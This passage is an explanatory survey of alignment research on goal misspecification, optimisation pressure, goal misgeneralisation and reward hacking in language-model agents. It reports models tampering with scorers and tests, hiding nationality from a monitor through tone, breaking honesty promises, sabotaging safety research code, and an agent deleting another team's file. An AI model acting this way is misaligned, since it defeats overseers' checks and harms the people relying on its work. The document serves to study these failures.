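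## How hard a system should search when its goal is imperfect

A designer can't close every loophole in a goal before the search begins, but can choose how hard the system searches. Marklund and colleagues argue that this choice is critical when a system has a fixed goal that scores only outcomes. If the system is capable enough and looks for the highest possible score, they expect catastrophe, but a weaker search can do better than no search.

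### The argument for catastrophe

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, because causing serious damage takes skill. The best average result an uninformed policy can achieve is V₀, which represents how things are before anyone deploys the system.

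Suppose that a very capable robot maximises an *uninformed reward function*, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. The robot would do whatever produced the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Let V̄ be the average true value of maximising the best such function, and σ̄ the standard deviation. True values run from −1 to 1, and Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. Their *safety threshold*, V†, lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and they call average performance below it catastrophic.

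An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which a system that understood its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face. An outcome here is a complete record of what happens, so any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The goal carries only limited information about what people want, because their preferences are too complex to write down in full.
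2. The designer fixes the goal before the system learns which outcomes it can attain.
3. The system learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
4. Any particular good outcome will probably be unattainable, so the goal must also rank a huge number of fallbacks correctly.
5. The true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes are attainable.
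6. Most outcomes are nearly worthless, so without enough information the goal will usually give a bad outcome the top score.

Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum amount of information. If the system's average true value is at least V†, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the goal r̂ carries about the true objective r\*. On the right, p<sub>att</sub>(o) is the attainability of outcome *o*, and Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p.

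Take a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2, of 0.01. The KL factor is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33 \text{ bits}$$

If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, a goal containing fewer than 2.33 million bits of information leads to catastrophe on average.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. One group, also chosen at random, is attainable, and the system picks the highest-scoring outcome in it. With an uninformed goal, this pick is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information, and the designer has to supply that much for each of the million groups because any of them could be the attainable one.

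### How much is 2.3 million bits?

It is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if attainability is much lower or safe outcomes are much harder to identify.

| Highest attainability of any outcome | Information needed | File size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
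| 1 in 1 trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

When a person says which of two answers is better, the choice conveys at most one bit. Collecting even 290 kilobytes (2.3 million bits) this way would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The requirement also depends on the baseline and the safety threshold. Reducing the baseline from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the KL factor from 2.3 to 5.6 bits. Lowering the safety threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the whole requirement from 2.3 million bits to about 60,000, so the theorem requires much less of a goal that only has to avoid the very worst results.

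Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers, estimating that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the goal might need millions or billions of fallbacks. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its goal depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

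This estimate is shaky because the theorem concerns the information needed to find *any* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Describing one outcome exactly may take terabytes, but if one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to find one. Safe outcomes might be far rarer than that, since almost every possible terabyte of logs is meaningless noise. But a short rule could exclude the noise, and the theorem's fifth premise doesn't allow for short rules.

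### Testing the premises

That premise is the least realistic. If disturbing 200 households is a bad result for a delivery van, so is disturbing 201, and no one has to tell the system so separately. Theorem 2 partly allows for this by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same true value. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole group. A group such as "the parcel arrives and the van disturbs at most 50 households" may be attainable almost every time, and the requirement would then fall to about 2.3 bits.

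Marklund and colleagues reply that generalisation is unlikely to help this much. They argue that in a predictable environment, similar outcomes should be attainable in the same circumstances. If either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, the group is no more likely to be attainable than a single member. But this all-or-nothing assumption is extreme, and similar outcomes often do substitute for one another. When roadworks close one quiet street, the next may still be open. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable one time in a million, at least one is attainable about one time in a thousand, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

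A designer can also leave the goal open to change while the system runs. People can correct the system as they watch it act, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they have not worked out when it would prevent a catastrophe.

The theorem assumes a system that fully maximises its score, but developers usually stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a goal that scores outcomes when people use it, although it might behave as if it were.

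### Learned concepts and guardrails

An informal argument raises the same worry without the theorem. A computer runs the scoring code as written, even if the programmer meant something else. If the score comes from a learned model, the highest-scoring input is often bizarre. For example, a search for the image that an image classifier scores highest may produce something like random static. While the system is confined to a game, programmers can fix such exploits one at a time because the system can't stop them. A system that plans well in the real world could foresee the correction and prevent it. This argument applies mainly to systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or planning, and much less to language models that mostly imitate human text.

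Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree considerably about the risk. The dissenters they cite include Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who published *AI is easy to control* in 2023, and Yann LeCun, who debated the subject with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that year.

One good argument against the theorem's conclusion is that a model trained on human writing already has some grasp of harm, consent and fairness, so the designer doesn't have to transmit these ideas bit by bit. The training text runs to trillions of bits, so even if only a tiny fraction of it reveals what people want, that fraction could easily exceed 2.3 million bits. Concepts also generalise, which weakens the fifth premise.

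A system can understand what people mean without that understanding affecting its score. Even if the score uses the system's learned concept of what people mean, a strong search looks for the highest-scoring cases, which may be the ones where the concept is wrong.

The other reply is to build guardrails into the goal. The designer of the grid agent could forbid it to change safety limits or edit the simulator. Marklund and colleagues respond that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list. This objection is less convincing against broad limits. A rule that lets the agent edit files in only one folder blocks many failures that nobody has thought of. But it also blocks useful work, and it fails if a capable search finds a way around it. In SocioHack, the benchmark of simulated rule systems, a trained model kept finding loopholes as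 the rules tightened.

The theorem's assumption about independent values is clearly false for many real choices, so the theorem doesn't prove that real systems with fixed goals will end in catastrophe. It does identify the main dispute, which is whether a score based on learned concepts stays accurate in the unfamiliar situations a strong search can reach.

### Moderate pressure and early stopping

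Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. A limited search then chooses

$$\hat P_\lambda \in \arg\max_P \Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)\Big)$$

where λ is the optimisation pressure. According to Theorem 3, however few bits the designer may use, there is a goal within that budget and a pressure above zero for which the system does better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies must sometimes turn out better than others.

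The proof uses a goal made of a scaled-down copy of the true objective and a lot of random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one, so a small amount of optimisation pressure helps on average. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the gain or how much pressure to use, and it doesn't cover every flawed goal. If a proxy overrates a common but worthless output, for example, even the slightest pressure can make things worse.

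*Early stopping* limits optimisation pressure by ending the search before it finishes. In the school example, the proxy keeps rising past the best stopping point, so somebody has to measure the true objective at least occasionally to know when to stop. Stopping before that point gives up real improvements, and continuing past it damages the true objective.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a model where its reward is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the penalty can do this depends on how often the reward is enormously wrong. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true value plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

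If the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. To build one, pick a very high reward level *t* and raise the probability of outputs above it to *c*/*t*. This adds about *c* or more to the average reward. Setting *c* to 10 gives these costs:

| Reward level *t* | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost if the original probability was 1/*t*³ | KL cost if it was e<sup>−*t*</sup> |
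|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the divergence from the starting model almost disappears. The model behaves as it did before nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, the model's average true value ends up no higher than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but they mean that optimisation achieves nothing, which is much milder than what Marklund and colleagues mean by "catastrophic".

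A KL penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scores too highly. A chatbot that returned the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every string, so rarer and larger errors remain possible.

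Light tails alone don't make the penalty safe. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score fell as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse.

Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. For example, if a trading system's reward cannot fall below a fixed minimum, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a large loss that already reaches the minimum. The KL penalty discourages good departures from the starting model as much as bad ones. When true value is light-tailed, any cap on KL divergence also limits how much true value can improve.

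### Settling for good enough

A *satisficing* system accepts any option that meets a minimum standard. Suppose the delivery firm's planner picks at random among the routes that take at most 35 minutes, which are B, C and D. Its routes disturb 88 households on average, compared with 200 for the planner that minimises driving time, and its average trip takes 31 minutes instead of 28.

The benefit of satisficing depends on how high the standard is. If the firm demands a trip of 30 minutes or less, only D qualifies, and the satisficer makes the same choice as the maximiser. Kwa and colleagues model this kind of search by selecting at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outputs back to what it was with no threshold.

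Modest goals can also lead to extreme behaviour. A system that needs to deliver only one parcel might still take extreme measures to make delivery more certain. A satisficer might also hand its task to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more precise way of settling for good enough. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It then works in three steps:

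1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have probability *q* under γ.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. So if *c* is a cost that the score leaves out and that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

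With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the system imitated the base distribution. Suppose people would choose each of 1,000 plans equally often. One plan is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, the rest do none, and the flawed score ranks the disaster first.

| Method | Chance of disaster | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (*q* = 1) | 0.1% | 1 |
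| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 |

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, because neither makes any output more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But the quantilizer's choice is at the 95th percentile of the score ranking on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. This illustrates Taylor's optimality theorem. If designers know only that the base distribution's expected cost is limited, no other method offers a better trade-off between the score and the worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer.

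By contrast, a system that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions may still settle on a single action. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that the penalty gives no protection if that action does huge harm that the score doesn't measure. Carey also shows that the best method depends on what the score might leave out.

| Hidden effects of an action | Method with the best guarantee |
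|---|---|
| Unlimited losses, no gains | Quantilizing, or imitating if the score has little to offer |
| Limited losses, unlimited gains | Maximising or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited losses and gains | Imitating |

Quantilizing can fail in the last case because the base distribution may be acceptable only due to a few actions with enormous hidden benefits. A quantilizer that drops those actions loses their benefits but still incurs the losses they had offset. Carey thinks this case fits fully autonomous tasks, whose actions can have far-reaching effects, good or bad. He thinks experiments should determine whether quantilizers suit narrower but still important tasks.

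The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that makes five separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

A quantilizer sacrifices some performance because it can choose only actions that the base distribution includes, and it usually does not choose the best of them. If the base distribution consists of human behaviour, the quantilizer cannot choose a brilliant plan that no person would ever try. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further by exploring systems with no utility function.

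### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

*Pessimistic scoring* leaves the search alone and reduces the score of any option that the scorer may be judging badly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-n. For a question *x* and answer *y*, they replace the reward model's score with

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

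Here T is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and P is a small network trained on typical answers to predict T. P usually predicts badly when an answer is unlike its training examples, so unfamiliar answers lose points. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a small language model, sampling up to 512 answers per question. They trained P only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

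| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps, but the last row shows that on the two harder sets, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the answer that P predicted most accurately. This suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there and that typical answers were more often right. The results don't show how the method would do on a task where the best answer is unusual.

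Yu and colleagues also prove that pessimistic scoring beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear model, under assumptions that they admit are strong. The method requires two extra network calculations per answer, which can run in parallel with the reward model. The main risk to performance is that it will reject an excellent answer because the answer is unfamiliar.

### Shorter planning with human approval

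Some exploits take several steps, with an early step that looks harmless and pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to set up such exploits by training each action only on its immediate reward. The system can still learn useful long-term behaviour, because an overseer judges how helpful each action is likely to be later and adds this judgement to the reward. In symbols, MONA chooses

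$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval. The overseer must not base this approval on what the action actually led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

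In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. It rarely triggered the monitor, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

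Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead a system planned in a simple grid game. The system was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. When it planned far enough ahead, it blocked the camera with one box and pushed both into the hole for extra reward. With accurate approval of its actions, a system that planned only one step ahead completed the task properly. With less accurate approval, it had to plan further ahead to perform well, but even with large errors, some planning horizon gave good results without the exploit.

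The source of the approval mattered a great deal. When Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to decide approval, the hidden signals about nationality returned, because they influenced the copy too. Expert forecasts could have the same problem, since forecasters might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and recommend approval without mentioning that the strategy was unintended.

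MONA doesn't stop exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also learn to mislead the overseer about how good an action is. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for someone to evaluate.

However, a system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 unless even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems before it did catastrophic harm.

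## When training produces a system with a goal of its own

Training compares policies only in the situations it includes. Two policies that behave identically there get the same score, no matter how differently they would behave elsewhere. So even an objective with no loopholes doesn't fully determine what the trained system will pursue.

### A green arrow at the exit

Suppose a developer trains a robot on mazes and rewards it only for reaching the exit. Every training maze happens to have a green arrow at the exit. A policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads for green arrows both solve every training maze, so further training on these mazes cannot distinguish them. Then someone puts the robot in a maze where the arrow is in a dead end. An exit-seeking robot still gets out, but an arrow-seeking robot goes efficiently to the dead end.

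Since the reward doesn't favour either policy, the result depends on other features of the training. The data matters: if the arrow is in the wrong place in 2% of the training mazes, arrow-seeking scores only 98%, and the reward begins to favour exit-seeking. The network's biases matter too, because a patch of green may be easier for it to detect than a gap in a wall. So does which policy the search discovers first, because a robot that already solves every maze by following arrows has no failures left to learn from.

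A *learned goal* is a goal that a trained system pursues, which may differ from its training objective. The robot's goal of reaching green arrows is an example. The robot can have this goal without running an internal search, so it might not count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines how such a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the system still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. The arrow-seeking robot is an example, since it earns a low score even though the objective it was trained on was correct. A robot that bumps into walls shows what the paper calls a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, in which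 a flawed reward gives a high score to unwanted behaviour, as it did for the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners.

The formal definition of "appears to pursue" compares two average probabilities of a course of events τ. The first, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is averaged across agents that pursue various rewards, and the second, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), across policies that pursue nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralises if its reward is low and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). In a small grid, this test put the probability of being an agent at 99.99% for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and at 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

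### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

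Success rates alone can hide this by making an agent look partly successful. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It ran past coins it could have collected.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze game in which the agent had to find cheese. They placed the cheese randomly within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Someone also has to suspect that location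 is a problem before they can vary it.

Their other tests show how hard it is to predict which goal a system will learn:

- They made the wall at the end of a CoinRun level permeable. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, but the part that chooses actions ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Two parts of one system had learned different proxies for the coin.
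- They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward hadn't specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the network's bias towards colour settled it.
- They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

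The last agent had come to treat collecting keys, a means to its reward, as something like a goal in itself. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than the reward did.

### Which habit spreads first

Language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits already in place, so the starting point matters even more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which habits will spread. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *p* of the sampled answers, and those answers have an average advantage Ā over the others in their group. Each batch of training then raises the behaviour's log-weight, which measures the model's tendency to produce it, by

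$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot p\cdot \bar A$$

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. In the maze example, suppose 10% of the robot's early attempts head for arrows, 2% head for exits and the rest fail. Arrow-seeking and exit-seeking earn exactly the same reward, so they have the same advantage, but arrow-seeking gains weight five times as fast because it is five times as common. It will probably dominate by the time the robot solves every maze. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same rich-get-richer effect.

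The Beam researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps predict its frequency afterwards, but that training can change it dramatically. Predictions improved when they combined the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

An agent can even keep a habit over a better alternative if the alternative is rare enough in its training data. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested agents in games where a key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in their earlier training data showed the switch, the agents learned to make it in nine of ten runs that compared answers in small groups. When examples were too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing habit and made the agents perform worse than before.

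### Turner's argument about reward

In CoinRun the agent didn't learn to seek coins, but it didn't learn to seek reward either. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that people should expect this. In most reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network, but the network may never observe the reward. If a cleaning robot earns a reward for picking up rubbish, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as "if rubbish is near, grab it". This doesn't require the robot to have a concept of reward. Eric Drexler had briefly made a similar point in 2019.

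The robot therefore won't necessarily try to seize the computer that records its reward, even if doing so would produce the highest possible reward. Training can strengthen this behaviour only if the robot tries it, and a robot that aims to collect rubbish has no reason to. Turner's argument doesn't cover a system that predicts how much reward it would get from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, because that system is designed to aim at reward.

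Several people have replied that selection can produce reward-seeking anyway. *Physics of RL* argues that any pattern of thought that goes along with high reward should become more common during training. One such pattern is "work out what the grader scores highly and do it", where the *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. This pattern is useful in almost every training task. A boat-racing agent could not reason about its grader, but language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models. They can reason about graders from the start, and training can then strengthen the habit.

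This is a good reply, but it applies equally to motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. For example, a model that satisfies the grader to avoid being modified gets the same score as one whose final aim is the grader's approval. Turner is therefore right that reward need not become a system's aim, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

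Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking, since a model can do either without the other.

| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the score | Writes code that only passes the tests, after working out that this will score higher | The CoastRunners boat |
| Behaves as intended | Writes proper code because a grader would probably catch a fake | Writes proper code without considering how anyone will score it |

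### How learning to cheat affects other behaviour

By mid-2025, language models were exploiting the way they were scored, and misunderstanding what users wanted couldn't explain it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered with scoring code to get impossibly high marks. When testers asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

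Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked, favouring ones that it found hard to solve honestly. At intervals they tested it for misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded. The tests included ordinary questions, a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, and a coding job in which the model could sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not misbehave in any of these tests.

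As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on the other tests. It tried to sabotage the research code 12% of the time. This is probably because cheating is associated with other kinds of bad conduct in human writing, so training that strengthened cheating also strengthened the other kinds.

The researchers then added a line to the training instructions that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards had not changed, so what the model learned also depended on whether it was breaking a rule or following an instruction. Later research found that this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, can still leave unwanted behaviour.

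Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable scores. Both learned to cheat reliably and also cheated in a chess test. But they sometimes missed shortcuts obvious to the researchers, and the habit carried over only partly to non-programming tasks. On the other hand, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 only on tasks without oversight, and its rate of cheating rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where it had to evade oversight.

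### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Let R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) be how often the model shows behaviour *f* when it believes that the grader favours *f* and the developer doesn't. The measure is then

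$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they convert both rates to log-odds first, so that rates close to 0% or 100% don't hide a shift.)

Describing only one party's preference had not worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The version that described two parties' preferences correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

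The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
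|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any documents. The main effect of the documents was therefore to make it honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though those documents described a leadership that preferred finishing the job. Later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style across 14 sets of tasks, while their choices between other parties changed much less.

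Højmark and colleagues found that learning to cheat had a similar effect. A version of GPT-OSS 120b that others had trained to exploit scores shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, and they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So at least some language models represent the grader and use that representation. Turner's argument allows for this but doesn't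 predict it.

It is harder to establish why a model sides with its grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* objects to describing o3 as a simple reward-seeker and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The model could be pleasing the grader as a final aim or as a means to something else, and it behaves the same way in both cases as long as a grader is present.

### Why varied training could make reward-seeking more likely

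Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring what makes traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

The formula from the Beam report gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, which appears in 10% of early answers there. Reasoning about the grader appears in only 0.1% of answers, but it works in every environment and has the same advantage. With 10 environments, each trick gains weight in only a tenth of the batches, but on average it still spreads ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 environments, the two spread equally fast, and with 1,000, reasoning about the grader spreads ten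 times as fast as each trick.

If reasoning about the grader starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments to be reinforced as much as tricks that work in only one environment. *Physics of RL* found this kind of trade-off in a toy model, where the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In real training, tricks often carry over between environments, which would weaken the effect.

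Varying the training tasks, as in CoinRun, can remove every misleading proxy except the grader's judgement. Moving the coin works because reaching the right-hand end of the level then no longer guarantees the reward. But no new task can separate what the grader rewards from the reward itself, because they are the same thing. A better grader would make reward-seeking less harmful during training, but wouldn't determine what the model does when nothing is grading it.

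### Less visible cheating

The December 2026 news reports of much less cheating come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

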